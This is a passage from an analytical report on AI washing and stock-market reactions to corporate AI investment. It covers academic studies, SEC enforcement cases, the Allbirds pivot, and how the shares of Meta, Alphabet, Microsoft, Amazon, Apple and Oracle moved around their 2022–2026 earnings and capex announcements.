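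Their headline count of AI washing is also weak evidence. They label a firm as a washer when its AI talk is in the top 30% for its industry and its investment over the following year is below the median, which describes 12.4% of firm-quarters. If talk and investment were unrelated, about 15% would qualify by chance (0.3 × 0.5). The firms that talked most were, if anything, slightly more likely than others to be investing. Because the label depends on later investment, the 7-point loss has the same hindsight problem as Li's draft.

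The paper's most persuasive evidence is that the firms Wen and Guo classed as AI washers had also been unusually keen to discuss blockchain and the metaverse between 2017 and 2021, but showed no sign of a related business afterwards. This suggests that some managers habitually promote whatever technology is popular. *Speculation in the Age of AI*, a conference paper that ranks firms by the gap between AI keywords and AI effort, also finds that investors overvalue washers, for about nine months.

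### Did spending catch up with the talk?

After ChatGPT's release, US executives' talk about AI rose sharply, but for a while capital and research spending did not rise similarly, according to *AI Hype or Reality?* (2024) by Bass, Dueholm and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

By 2025 this had changed, but mostly because of a few companies. In *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?*, Kalyani and Huiyu Li (2026) measured how often and how positively firms discussed AI. By the third quarter of 2025, they classed nearly a quarter of listed firms as AI-positive. Investment at these firms grew about 25 percentage points faster than at other firms in the first three quarters of that year. But the largest 1% of firms accounted for 10 of the 11 percentage points that AI-positive firms added to capital investment growth, and most of that came from Amazon,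 Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. Many other AI-positive firms barely raised their investment.

The four giants' talk about AI is not empty in the sense that Li studied, because they are buying the equipment, though critics may still have other grounds to object to their spending. AI washing is more plausible among the many smaller firms that talk about AI as enthusiastically but have smaller budgets. Those firms might still be using AI, since renting computing power from Amazon or Microsoft doesn't show up in their capex.

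It is much harder to tell from managers' statements whether the spending makes firms more productive. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) analysed about 490,000 earnings calls from 2000 to 2025. About 95% of the sentences that linked AI to productivity were about future gains, compared with roughly three-quarters of other sentences about productivity. The share was similarly high in 2023 and 2025, so after two more years of experience with generative AI, managers still reported few gains they had already achieved.

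### A new name and a 582% jump

A company's shares sometimes soar when it changes little except how it describes itself. Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau (2001) found that companies that adopted internet-style names during the dot-com boom had abnormal returns of about 74% over the ten days around the announcement. The effect was similar whether or not the company did much business online, which suggests that investors weren't carefully forecasting cash flows. The gains didn't reverse in the months that followed, but the name changes came in 1998 and 1999, before the crash. In a 2005 follow-up, Cooper and other colleagues found that companies that dropped their internet names after the boom gained about 64% over 60 days.

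The best-known AI example is the shoe company Allbirds. Its revenue had roughly halved since 2022, and on April 14, 2026 it was worth about $21 million, or $2.49 a share. The next day it announced that it would leave the shoe business and sell AI computing services. Wahba (2026), in *From wool sneakers to GPUs*, called this a "desperate AI pivot". The share price reached $24.31 that day and closed at $16.99, up 582%, according to Footwear Magazine.

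The share price fell 36% the next day (Longport, *Allbirds' AI Dream Lasted Only One Day*). Short sellers had quickly bet against the stock, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence (2026). Later that month the price was 65% below its peak (Barchart, *How Long Will It Take for a Dramatic AI Pivot to Start*), which works out at about $8.50, still more than three times the price before the announcement. By mid-June the company had renamed itself Smartbird, hired a new chief executive and doubled its financing to $100 million, but it had no customers or data centres (Constantin, 2026, *Allbirds renames itself Smartbird in AI pivot*).

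The jump to $16.99 added about $127 million to the company's value. A one-in-ten chance of building a business worth $1.3 billion would justify that, but it's hard to see why a failing shoe company with no AI business would have such a chance. The new financing doesn't explain the jump either, because the investors who provide it expect something of equal value in return.

Allbirds is good evidence that AI talk alone can sharply raise a share price, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens, because journalists tend to write about the name changes that work. A company worth $21 million is also much easier to misprice than one worth trillions, since a small group of excited buyers can move its price.

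### When exaggeration becomes fraud

A precedent for Allbirds is Long Island Iced Tea, a drinks company that renamed itself Long Blockchain in 2017. Its shares jumped 200% overnight, and the SEC later opened an investigation, according to Footwear Magazine. A company can legally change its name or strategy as long as it doesn't lie to investors about the change.

The SEC brought its first AI-washing cases in March 2024, against two small investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. They paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges of making false claims about their use of AI. In January 2025 the agency acted against a listed company, Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had not told investors that the system first ran on another company's technology, and it had claimed that its own later version eliminated the need for human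 order-taking, although most orders still required human help. The SEC imposed no fine, citing the company's cooperation and poor finances.

That April, prosecutors brought a more serious case against Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate. They alleged that he raised over $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers in the Philippines were completing them by hand.

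These cases all concern claims about what a product or firm was already doing, which investigators can check. Promises are harder to challenge. American law gives companies considerable protection from private lawsuits over forward-looking statements that carry adequate warnings. If 95% of what managers say about AI and productivity is about the future, shareholders will struggle to sue over most of it.

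Shareholders have sued even the largest companies over their claims about AI. In June 2025, they sued Apple, alleging that it had misled them about how soon it could add advanced AI features to its voice assistant, Siri. Shareholders have to show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly, and that this caused their losses. Showing the cause is especially difficult when AI news is moving the whole market. Keystone describes a sell-off, nicknamed the "SaaSpocalypse", in which software companies lost billions of dollars in value over fears that AI would disrupt their business, then recovered much of it the next day. A company accused of AI washing can argue that its shares would have fallen in such a sell-off whatever its managers had said.

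## Do investors reward real AI investment, and do results follow?

Firms that have invested seriously in AI often have higher valuations than firms that haven't, but researchers have not shown that AI is the reason. There is even less evidence that the investment has improved their results. Decades of research from before the AI boom on how investors react to corporate spending suggest what to expect.

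### How investors react to spending plans

McConnell and Muscarella (1985), in *Corporate Capital Expenditure Decisions and the Market Value of the Firm*, collected 658 announcements of company-wide capital budgets that American firms made between 1975 and 1981. They compared each budget with the firm's previous one and measured the share's return over two days, the day the news appeared in print and the day before. Industrial firms' shares rose 1.2% on average when the firms raised their budgets, against 0.2% in a normal two-day period, and fell 1.5% when they cut them. Leaving out announcements that came with other company news made little difference.

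The study also used public utilities as a check. Regulators are supposed to set utilities' prices so that new investment earns exactly the return investors require. Extra spending should then leave a utility's value unchanged, and utilities' shares barely reacted. For industrial firms, the reaction depended on what the money was for. Their shares rose 1.8% when they raised budgets for general plant and equipment, but fell by about 0.5% when the money was for exploration and development, as at an oil company. Brailsford similarly describes investment news as "context specific".

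The average reaction seems too large for the extra spending alone to explain, though. The typical change in budget was worth less than 1% of the firm's market value, so for the spending alone to raise that value by 1%, each extra dollar would have to buy an asset worth more than two dollars. Investors more likely took a bigger budget as a sign that business was going well. If so, the share price was responding to the firm's prospects as well as to the investment, a problem that also affects research on AI investment.

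### Heavy investors tend to do worse later

Titman, Wei and Xie (2003), in *Capital Investments and Stock Returns*, looked at what happened to shares in the years after heavy investment. They scored each firm as follows:

abnormal investment = (capex ÷ sales this year) ÷ (average of capex ÷ sales over the previous three years) − 1

A firm that spends 15% of its sales on capex after averaging 10% scores 0.5. Titman and his co-authors ranked about 1,600 American firms a year on this score and followed their returns between 1973 and 1996. After adjustment for firm size, recent returns and the ratio of book value to market value, the 40% of firms with the lowest scores beat the 40% with the highest by about 2% a year for five years, or roughly 10% in total. Cooper, Gulen and Schill (2008) later reported similarly low returns for firms whose total assets grow quickly.

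Titman and colleagues attribute the gap to empire building, in which managers expand a firm for their own benefit and investors are slow to notice. The gap was about 2.7% a year among firms with plenty of cash, whose managers have more freedom to waste it, and 0.9% among the rest, although the difference between these figures was not statistically significant. The gap disappeared between 1984 and 1989, when wasteful managers risked a hostile takeover.

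About a quarter of the first-year gap arose in the 12 trading days around quarterly results, which make up about 5% of the trading year. Investors seem to have expected too much and been disappointed when the results came out. As with the accruals research, one could object that firms that invest heavily are safer, so their shareholders accept a lower return, but then the gap should build up evenly over the year.

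The biggest AI spenders would probably score high on this measure. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) shows that Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft have sharply increased capex relative to revenue since 2023. The old pattern is a reason for caution about that spending, but it is weak evidence about any one company, because one company's share price can easily move more than 2% in a day.

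McConnell and Muscarella's study would be hard to repeat for AI capex, because the four big spenders publish their plans within a few weeks of one another each quarter. Three years of announcements would provide only 48 events, many of them days apart. Researchers have mostly studied AI hiring, company filings and share price movements instead.

### Early studies of AI investment

Babina, Fedyk, He and Hodson (2024) measured AI investment by how many AI workers firms employed in the 2010s. Firms that invested more grew faster in sales, employment and market value, but did not become more productive. Shen (2026) notes in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* that the growth came mainly from product innovation.

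Lui, Lee and Ngai (2022), however, found that share prices fell on average when firms announced AI investments. The two findings are compatible, because investors may dislike the initial cost and change their minds when new products sell. Li's findings on AI staff also suggest a delay, since shares did not clearly react around the time firms reported results but did well over the following year. This early work mostly concerns machine learning before ChatGPT, when AI budgets were far smaller.

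Basnet, Elias and colleagues studied the 2005 to 2018 annual reports of about 3,000 American companies in *Analyzing the market's reaction to AI narratives in corporate filings*. They sorted mentions of AI by hand into concrete plans (about 60%), vague statements and irrelevant references. When a firm first described a concrete AI plan, its Tobin's Q (market value relative to assets) rose, while vague and irrelevant mentions had no effect. Firms with AI disclosures then spent more on research and filed more patents, and later had modest productivity gains.

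Basnet and colleagues call the effect on value causal because they compared each firm with itself over time and found no sign that firms with AI plans were trending differently beforehand. Comparing each firm with itself rules out permanent differences between firms as the explanation, but not something that changed at about the same time as the AI plan, such as the arrival of a better chief executive.

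### AI adoption and valuation since ChatGPT

Yu and colleagues provide more recent evidence, covering 510 large American firms from 2016 to 2025. They used an AI model to score each firm from 1 (no adoption) to 5 (AI deeply embedded across the business), based on the passages about AI in its annual reports. In 2025, 11% of firms scored 5 and another 10% scored 4, meaning they used AI in production and expected financial gains from it. The scores rely on what firms write about themselves, but firms face legal penalties for misleading statements in these reports. Across industries, the scores also closely match data on which businesses pay for AI products.

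Outside the technology sector, firms that scored 5 for depth of AI adoption had a Tobin's Q about 61% higher than firms that scored 1. (The study reports 48% because it reads the log difference directly as a percentage.) But when the researchers compared each firm with its own earlier years, the premium became a 23% discount. Much of the discount came from two companies, Align Technology and Paycom, which had lost value for other reasons. Yu and colleagues see the vanishing premium as a hint that highly valued firms are more likely to adopt AI in the first place.

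Technology firms did gain value as they adopted AI. A technology firm's Q was about 13% higher when it was exploring AI, and 15% higher when AI was deeply embedded, than in its own years at a score of 1. Investors apparently valued early exploration almost as much as deep adoption. The premium disappeared when the researchers also compared each firm with others in its sector in the same year. Most likely, investors marked up the whole technology sector as AI spread and gave no clear extra reward to the firms that used it most.

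The results for profit look better. Among non-technology firms, the net profit margin (net income as a share of revenue) was about 3 percentage points lower during AI pilots than before adoption, and about 13 points higher once AI was deeply embedded. Technology firms with deep adoption gained about 5 points. This pattern resembles the productivity J-curve, in which costs come first and benefits later.

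But only 19 non-technology firms reached the top score, so a few unusually successful companies could produce the 13-point gain. The margins are also based on net income, so a rise in the value of a stake in another company would increase them even if AI did nothing for the firm's own products. This could affect Amazon and Alphabet, which have both had the top score since 2023. The researchers found no link between AI adoption and revenue per employee, their measure of productivity. They also found no link with capex relative to revenue, probably because most firms rent their AI from a cloud provider.

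### Shares that rise when AI use grows

Another approach is to infer from share prices which firms investors expect AI to help. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, used data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models. The data cover 380 trillion tokens, the small chunks of text that models process, between January 2024 and April 2026. The researchers combined weekly growth in tokens, spending and active users into one index of growth in AI use. For each share, they then estimated:

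weekly return = a + (AI beta × growth in AI use) + (market beta × market return) + unexplained part

The AI beta measures how the share moves when AI use grows unusually fast, after allowing for the general market. If growth in AI use is one unit above normal in a week when the market is flat, a share with an AI beta of 2% would typically return 2 percentage points more than usual, and one with an AI beta of −2% would return 2 points less.

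Every week the researchers estimated AI betas from the previous 13 weeks, sorted about 3,400 American shares into five equal groups by beta, and recorded their returns the following week. The highest-beta group beat the lowest by 0.60% a week. The table shows the gap in other versions of the test.

| Version of the test | Gap per week |
|---|---|
| Main result, with larger firms counting for more | 0.60% |
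| All firms counting equally | 0.29% |
| AI beta adjusted for movements in semiconductor shares | 0.35% |
| Leaving out weeks when a leading AI developer released a major model | 0.34% |
| AI beta based only on use of closed models, such as GPT and Claude | 0.52% |
| AI beta based only on use of open-weight models | 0.23% (not significant) |
| Developed markets abroad | 0.10% |
| Emerging markets | 0.05% (not significant) |

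A gap of 0.60% a week is more than 30% a year before trading costs, compared with about 2% a year in Titman's study. There are two main explanations. Investors may demand a higher return for owning shares that would suffer if AI progress stalled. Or AI may have advanced faster than they expected, so the firms likely to benefit kept receiving good news. Borri and colleagues consider both possible. The second more plausibly explains most of the gap, because 30% a year would be an extraordinary reward for risk and the returns cover only 108 weeks of very rapid AI progress.

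Share prices around model releases fit that explanation. The researchers examined 29 major releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. From the release date to five trading days later, the high-beta group beat the low-beta group by 1.7%, or by 0.9% after adjusting for standard risk factors. But more than half of the weekly gap remained when they excluded release weeks, so it doesn't depend only on a few launches. Investors may also have learned about AI's progress gradually, for example from customers' spending.

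The AI betas are rough estimates because each relies on only 13 weekly returns. A volatile share can land in the top or bottom group by chance, and shares in those two groups were about twice as volatile as shares in the middle group. The gap remained positive after a statistical correction for noisy estimates, but the ranking of any single company is unreliable.

### Why an AI beta doesn't measure competence

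A firm can have a high AI beta without being good at using AI. A power company's shares may rise with AI use because data centres need electricity, even if nobody at the company uses AI. Conversely, a software firm with excellent AI engineers may have a negative AI beta if investors fear that customers will use AI to replace its product.

The actual rankings are also mixed. Among the largest American companies, the advertising software firm AppLovin had the highest average AI beta and the vaccine maker Moderna the lowest. The travel company Expedia and the power company NRG Energy were near the top, while AMD, which designs and sells AI processors, was near the bottom. Retail had one of the highest industry averages, while the average for high technology was close to zero. The return gap is therefore poor evidence either that investors overpay for big AI budgets or that they reward skill.

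### What happened at firms with high AI betas

AI betas seem to predict which firms will invest more. Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, estimated each firm's AI beta in late September 2025 and added up its capex over the next three financial quarters. Firms with an AI beta one standard deviation higher spent about 9.6% more than similar firms that had spent the same amount a year earlier. Research spending showed no such difference.

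Investors apparently predicted, at least roughly, which firms would expand. But AI betas alone explained only about 3% of the variation in capex growth. The figures also include all capital spending, so a retailer's new warehouses count as much as a cloud provider's chips. The study doesn't show whether the extra investment earned a good return.

The same researchers estimated a second beta using only tokens from AI agents, systems that use outside software to carry out tasks in several steps. Firms with a higher agentic beta were later more likely to mention AI agents in official filings and on earnings calls. When the researchers tested the two betas together, firms with a higher general AI beta were not more likely to mention agents. This is further evidence that the general AI beta measures something other than how much AI a firm uses.

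A one-standard-deviation increase in agentic beta was also associated with 2.1% slower growth in job adverts over six months. The difference was 4.7% after the September 2025 release of Claude Code 2.0, an AI coding agent. There was no difference before the release, so AI agents are a plausible cause. The decline was concentrated in jobs below senior level. If agents are the cause, some firms are already getting work done with fewer new hires. That could eventually raise operating income, but the study doesn't measure profit, and the cost of the agents may offset some of the savings.

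### Does AI investment cause the higher valuation?

All these studies have to deal with the possibility that success causes AI investment. For example, a retailer might learn in January that its main rival is closing, and its shares would jump at once. In June it might spend some of its new income on an AI team, and the following year its sales would rise quickly because it had taken over the rival's customers. A researcher would see a firm that invested in AI, had a high valuation and then grew quickly, even if the AI team achieved nothing.

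Yu and colleagues recognise that firms may adopt AI because they already expect demand to rise, in which case good prospects would cause both the investment and the later success. Measuring AI investment a year before the results is a common precaution, but it wouldn't solve this problem, because such firms do set up their AI teams before the extra sales arrive.

A high share price can also cause investment directly. Polk and Sapienza describe earlier research in which firms that depend on selling new shares invest more when those shares are overpriced, because they can raise money cheaply. Investment can also rise with share prices when shares are not mispriced. Ovtchinnikov and McConnell find in *Capital Market Imperfections and the Sensitivity of Investment to Stock Prices* that the link between the two depends on a firm's debt, spare cash and risk of financial distress, and not on signs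 that its shares are underpriced. One reason might be that better prospects both raise the share price and reassure lenders, so an indebted firm can borrow for projects it already wanted to pursue.

Differences in firm size also make it hard to tell what AI did for the companies being compared. In the technology sector, firms with deep AI adoption have far more employees than firms with little. Large firms can spread the cost of an AI system over more sales, and they tend to have better data and more money for experiments that fail.

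Good management is the hidden cause that matters most to the critics' claim. Well-run firms may adopt AI early and also run the rest of their business well. Investors would then be valuing these firms highly for their competence, and AI adoption would mainly be a sign of it. Yu and colleagues say they couldn't control for management quality, so their results can't separate this possibility from a real effect of AI.

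A better test needs something that changes a firm's AI investment without changing its other prospects. Babina and her co-authors used the supply of AI graduates. Some firms already recruited from universities that happened to be strong in AI research, which made it easier for them to hire AI staff when the technology spread. This test is imperfect because those universities may also produce excellent graduates in other subjects.

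The release of ChatGPT provided another test, because it surprised investors and almost no firm had any control over it. Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (summarised by Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski) measured firms' exposure to generative AI by how much of their employees' work it could affect. After the release, shares in the most exposed firms gained about 5% relative to those in the least exposed. The employees were already in place before the release, so the rise in share prices could not have caused the exposure. This is good evidence that investors expected AI to make some firms more valuable. But they were responding to what AI might do for a firm's workforce, before most of those firms had spent much on it or shown they could use it well.

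## How have the shares of large technology firms responded to their AI spending?

Shares in the four biggest AI spenders often move by 5–10% or more on the day after quarterly results. Some of their largest one-day gains and losses have followed plans for higher capital spending. By mid-2026 investors had become much warier of this spending, though the results and forecasts announced with it seem to have mattered at least as much to share prices.

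These firms usually publish results just after the New York stock market closes. Some trading continues that evening ("after hours"), but most investors first react the next day, and the price can change a lot in between, so the table uses the next day's close. The rows before October 2025 are well-known large moves, so they overstate the typical reaction.

| Close | Firm | Capex plan | Results against forecasts | Share move | S&P 500 |
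|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 27, 2022 | Meta | $34–39bn for 2023, up from $32–33bn for 2022 | Revenue above, profit below | −24.6% | −0.6% |
| Feb 2, 2023 | Meta | 2023 plan cut to $30–33bn | Revenue above | +23.3% | +1.5% |
| Apr 25, 2024 | Meta | Raised to $35–40bn | Above, but weak revenue outlook | −10.6% | −0.5% |
| Feb 5, 2025 | Alphabet | $75bn, up from about $53bn in 2024 | Revenue slightly below | −7.3% | +0.4% |
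| Oct 30, 2025 | Alphabet | Raised to $91–93bn | Above | +2.5% | −1.0% |
| Oct 30, 2025 | Meta | Floor raised, to $70–72bn | Above, before a one-off tax charge | −11.3% | −1.0% |
| Oct 30, 2025 | Microsoft | Faster growth than planned | Above | −2.9% | −1.0% |
| Oct 31, 2025 | Amazon | Raised to about $125bn | Above | +9.6% | +0.3% |
| Jan 29, 2026 | Meta | $115–135bn, up from $72bn in 2025 | Above, with a strong outlook | +10.4% | −0.1% |
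| Jan 29, 2026 | Microsoft | Record quarterly spending | Above, but cloud growth slowed slightly | −10.0% | −0.1% |
| Feb 5, 2026 | Alphabet | $175–185bn, up from $91bn in 2025 | Above | −0.5% | −1.2% |
| Feb 6, 2026 | Amazon | $200bn, up from $128bn in 2025 | Revenue above, profit slightly below | −5.6% | +2.0% |
| Jul 23, 2026 | Alphabet | Raised to as much as $205bn | Cloud revenue far above | More than −7% | (Index of seven big technology firms: −4.8%) |
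| Oct 22, 2026 | Meta | Floor raised, to $135–145bn | Revenue above, profit below after a legal charge | −7% | −1.2% |
| Oct 29, 2026 | Alphabet | Unchanged at $195–205bn | Below | −12.6% | −0.3% |
| Oct 29, 2026 | Microsoft | Quarterly spending below its own forecast | Cloud revenue above | Slightly down | −0.3% |
| Oct 30, 2026 | Amazon | Unchanged at about $220bn | Slightly below | −1.4% | −1.8% |

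### Meta's crash and recovery

In October 2022 Meta announced plans for more capex, much of it for AI computing, while its revenue was shrinking and its virtual-reality division was losing billions of dollars a year. Its shares fell by almost a quarter the next day. Within weeks it laid off 11,000 people, and in February 2023 it cut its capex plan and announced a $40 billion share buyback. The share price jumped 23% in a day and almost tripled over 2023.

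This is hard to reconcile with the idea that investors reward AI spending regardless of results. But it isn't clear evidence that they reward companies for spending less on AI either, because Meta also cut other costs and its advertising revenue started growing again.

Operating results also appear to have played a large role over the longer term. Meta's share price rose fivefold, from about $130 just before the 2022 crash to about $650 after its October 2026 results. Over the same four years, its quarterly operating income roughly quadrupled, from $5.7 billion to $22.9 billion before a legal charge. Most of the rise in the share price came with a similar rise in profit, though enthusiasm for AI may explain some of it.

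### Higher spending, opposite reactions

In October 2025 all four firms raised their spending plans and reported better results than analysts expected. Amazon's shares then rose almost 10% while Meta's fell 11%. One plausible reason is that Amazon rents computing power to other companies, and its cloud business was growing faster than it had in years. Meta had no such customers and had to recover its AI spending through its own products.

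Three months later Meta planned to raise capex by at least 60% and forecast much higher revenue than analysts expected, and its shares rose 10%. Microsoft's shares fell 10% on the same day, after record spending and a slight slowdown in Azure, its cloud business. Investors seem to have accepted very large budgets when sales were growing faster than they had expected.

That became less true in July 2026. Alphabet raised its capex plan and reported its first negative quarterly free cash flow since its 2004 listing. Its shares fell more than 7% even though its cloud revenue had grown 82%, according to Wittenstein and Vlastelica. Investors also sold shares in other big spenders that day, before those firms had reported results.

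Even then, factors other than spending also mattered. Microsoft's shares rose 9% after hours on July 29, which *Microsoft's stock rises 9% on strong Azure revenue growth* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) attributes to Azure's growth and steady capital expenditure. Amazon raised its spending plan for the year from $200 billion to $220 billion, mainly because memory chips had become more expensive. The stock market rose the following day, and *Stocks Rise on Big Amazon Earnings Beat* (Venema, 2026) attributes much of the rise to Amazon's profit.

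By that time, investors were paying less than usual for each dollar of expected profit at two of the four firms. Wittenstein and Vlastelica report that Microsoft's shares cost 19 times its expected annual profit, against a ten-year average of 27, and Meta's cost about 14 times, against an average of 20. If investors had been paying extra for AI spending, these ratios should have been high. The low ratios suggest that investors doubted the profit forecasts, wanted a higher return for the risk, or both.

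### The October 2026 results

The first reactions in October 2026 were a poor guide to where the shares closed the next day.

| Firm | After hours | Next close |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Up as much as 5%, then 2% | −7% |
| Microsoft | +5% | Slightly down |
| Alphabet | −10% | −12.6% |
| Amazon | More than −6% | −1.4% |

**Meta** reported first, on October 21. Its revenue rose 26% and beat forecasts, but free cash flow was negative for the first time since 2012. MarketWatch's *Meta's stock rises as investors glimpse an opportunity* (2026) attributed that evening's rise in the shares to investors' confidence in Meta's AI plans, especially Muse, its new personal assistant. One analyst thought investors liked "the combination of strong growth and aggressive AI investment". By the next morning the shares were down 3%, and other reporters attributed the fall to the same AI investment.

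Meta had raised the bottom of its capex range from $130 billion to $135 billion and left the top at $145 billion. This raised the midpoint by $2.5 billion to $140 billion, roughly what analysts already expected (Gerut, 2026, *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). The 7% fall in Meta's share price erased about $125 billion of market value, 50 times the change in the midpoint, so even wasting the whole $2.5 billion would explain very little of the fall.

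Investors may instead have been worried about later years. A filing on October 22 showed that Meta had committed to far more future spending than it had reported in July, mostly on computing power and data-centre leases (Moadel, 2026, *Meta Falls 3% as Higher AI Spending Outlook Overshadows Earnings Beat*). This increase could well be what changed overnight.

There was other news about Meta, though. A judge had ordered it to pay $25 billion in a privacy case hours before the results. The company had also booked a $10 billion charge for a settlement over young people's safety, and it announced a new class of non-voting shares that would help Mark Zuckerberg keep control.

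Investors also sold other technology shares heavily on October 22, when an index of chipmakers fell almost 6%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as AI spending jitters spark tech sell-off* (2026). This fall suggests that investors doubted the spending could continue, because chip shares should have risen if investors had simply expected Meta to pay its suppliers more. However, the equipment maker Lam Research also hurt the sector by warning of supply delays. Tesla's shares fell 3.1% even though it cut its capex forecast from $25 billion to $20 billion, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Sinks 694 Points as Meta Stock Slumps*.

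Miller (2026) calculated in *Google parent Alphabet suffers nearly $500B Wall Street wipeout* that **Alphabet** lost nearly $500 billion of market value the day after it reported results on October 28. It was the shares' worst day since they began trading. Alphabet hadn't changed its capex plan, and the surprises were elsewhere, although many headlines blamed AI spending for the fall.

Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 365 Points on Big Alphabet Miss* reports that Alphabet's revenue was $127.6 billion, only 0.2% below forecasts. Earnings were $2.67 a share, 11% below the expected $3.00. The earnings figure seems to leave out losses on Alphabet's stakes in other companies. Growth in search advertising slowed from 17% to 12%, which one analyst thought was the most important part of the results. Cloud revenue roughly doubled but was less than a quarter of the total.

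A 12.6% fall may look like an overreaction to slower growth in one business, but valuations are very sensitive to growth. If a firm's yearly cash C grows at a constant rate g forever and investors require a return r, the firm is worth:

value = C/(r − g)

If investors require a return (r) of 9% and expect long-run growth (g) of 5%, the firm is worth 25 times its yearly cash flow. If they lower g to 4.5%, it is worth about 22 times, a fall of 11%. A cut of that size could therefore account for most of Alphabet's fall, though nobody can observe investors' growth expectations directly.

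Alphabet's spending probably made the disappointment worse. Its long-term debt had risen from $21.6 billion to $125.1 billion in a year, and interest rates were high. A firm that has committed to huge costs is less able to absorb weak sales, so the same slowdown would have mattered less to a company with little capital spending.

**Microsoft** reported the same evening. Bishop's *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (2026) reports that Azure's revenue grew 48%, more than expected, and that capex was $45.2 billion, below the company's forecast of more than $50 billion. Investors had reason to welcome both figures, and the shares were up 5% that evening, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Shares Jump 5% as Azure Growth Boosts Quarterly Earnings* (2026), but they closed slightly lower the next day. The sharp fall in Alphabet's shares may have dragged them down, although most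 American shares rose that day.

**Amazon** reported third-quarter results on October 29. Revenue was 0.1% below forecasts and earnings per share were about 4% below. Its cloud business, AWS, grew 39%, the fastest rate in nearly five years, but the shares fell more than 6% after hours. ABC News' *Amazon's 3Q results miss analysts' estimates* (2026) attributes the drop to investors' focus on the core business. Amazon kept its capital spending plan at about $220 billion, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, projected that AWS would grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

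Amazon's shares were still down 5.6% just after the market opened on October 30, according to *亚马逊股价下跌5.6%* (2026) in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻. They recovered most of the loss and closed down 1.4%, while the S&P 500 fell 1.8% and its technology sector fell 4.2%. Amazon's shares therefore did slightly better than the market, even though the company had burned through $42.4 billion of cash in 12 months, as JC Post's *Why Wall Street tumbled to its worst day since June* (2026) reports. The evening price alone would have made investors' reaction look worse than it was.

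### Which firms gained most in 2025 and 2026?

One-day moves may not reflect judgements that investors form over months. By mid-December 2025, Alphabet's shares had gained about 62% for the year, Microsoft's 13%, Apple's 12%, Meta's 10% and Amazon's 1%, while the S&P 500 had gained roughly 16% (Roberts and Kahn, 2025, *Microsoft, Apple, Meta, and Amazon’s stocks are lagging the S&P 500*).

How much these firms spent doesn't explain the differences in their share-price gains. Amazon's shares gained the least even though it spent the most. Apple spent a small fraction of what the others did, and its shares gained about as much as Microsoft's.

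Roberts and Kahn attribute the differences to how well each firm was doing in AI. Google had improved its Gemini models, added AI to its search engine without losing advertising revenue, and designed chips that other AI developers wanted to use. In their view, Microsoft's Copilot assistant had failed to impress, Meta's Llama models had fallen behind, and Amazon's chips were not among the best. If they are right, investors were rewarding something close to operational AI competence, which contradicts the critics' claim.

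Their explanation is plausible, but they wrote it after the returns were known. Alphabet also had good news besides Google's AI. In September 2025 a judge decided not to make the company sell its Chrome browser, and its shares rose 9% in a day.

The ranking then changed. By late July 2026 Microsoft's shares had fallen 21% since the start of the year and Meta's almost 10%, while Amazon's were roughly flat and the S&P 500 was up 8.3%. By October 22 Microsoft was up about 10% for the year, and Meta was down about 1% after its results that day. Alphabet, the strongest performer of 2025, was down about 9% for the year by October 29, when the S&P 500 was up almost 13%. Alphabet's shares had already fallen by a fifth from their peak before it reported its results, according to prices from the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *投资亏损86亿美元，谷歌母公司第三季度净利润下降25%、股价大跌10%* (2026).

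AI products alone can't easily explain this reversal, because Alphabet's cloud business was growing about twice as fast as Microsoft's in the third quarter and Alphabet's overall operating income rose 30%. The change was in how the firms compared with expectations. At the start of 2026 investors had high hopes for Alphabet, so even good growth could disappoint them. In July many thought Microsoft was falling behind, so its strong cloud growth was a pleasant surprise.

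Spending may also have contributed. Alphabet had raised its spending plan and run out of free cash flow, while Microsoft spent less than it had forecast. Overall, returns in these two years corresponded more closely to results relative to expectations than to the size of the budget or the quality of the AI.

### Apple spent little and still couldn't avoid the AI boom

Apple looks like a natural comparison because it has mostly paid other companies for AI models instead of building huge data centres. Its shares lagged the S&P 500 in 2025, and Roberts and Kahn blamed its "sparse and disappointing" record in AI. By late July 2026 the shares had gained 23% for the year, including 15% in July, and Wittenstein and Vlastelica thought investors were rewarding the firm for avoiding big AI outlays. Apple's strategy had hardly changed, but the low spending that had looked like weakness when investors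 admired AI looked prudent once they worried about the cost.

Apple (2026) then reported that revenue for the quarter to September rose 12% to $114.5 billion and earnings per share rose 14%. Without refunds of import tariffs, earnings per share would have risen about 11%. The shares fell anyway, as investors worried about expensive memory chips and slower growth in services, according to MacDailyNews' *Despite posting record earnings, Apple stock swoons* (2026).

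Memory had become expensive largely because AI data centres need so much of it. Rivals' AI spending was therefore raising Apple's costs. This makes Apple a poor control group, because its share price could fall partly as a result of AI spending even though Apple did little of it.

### Oracle's leap and fall

Oracle, a business-software company that also rents out data centres, is the critics' strongest example. On September 9, 2025, it reported revenue and profit slightly below forecasts. But the value of its signed, unfulfilled contracts had jumped from $138 billion to $455 billion in three months, mostly because of AI customers. Its shares rose 36% the next day, their biggest one-day gain since 1992.

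The rise in Oracle's share price added about $244 billion to its market value, while its contracted revenue grew by $317 billion. For those extra contracts alone to justify the rise, Oracle would have had to keep 77 cents of every dollar as profit, even before discounting for the years it would take to collect the money. Data centres cost far too much to build and run for Oracle to keep that much. Either investors were counting on a great deal of business that Oracle had not yet signed, or they overpaid.

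News outlets soon reported that about $300 billion of the contracts came from OpenAI, which expected revenue of only about $13 billion that year. Some investors began to ask whether OpenAI could pay and how Oracle would finance the data centres. In December Oracle raised its capex plan for the financial year from $35 billion to $50 billion. Its contracts had grown again, to $523 billion, but the shares fell 11% in a day. They ended 2025 at about $195, 41% below their close after the September jump and 19% below their price before it. In February 2026 Oracle said it planned to raise $45–50 billion that year by borrowing and selling shares.

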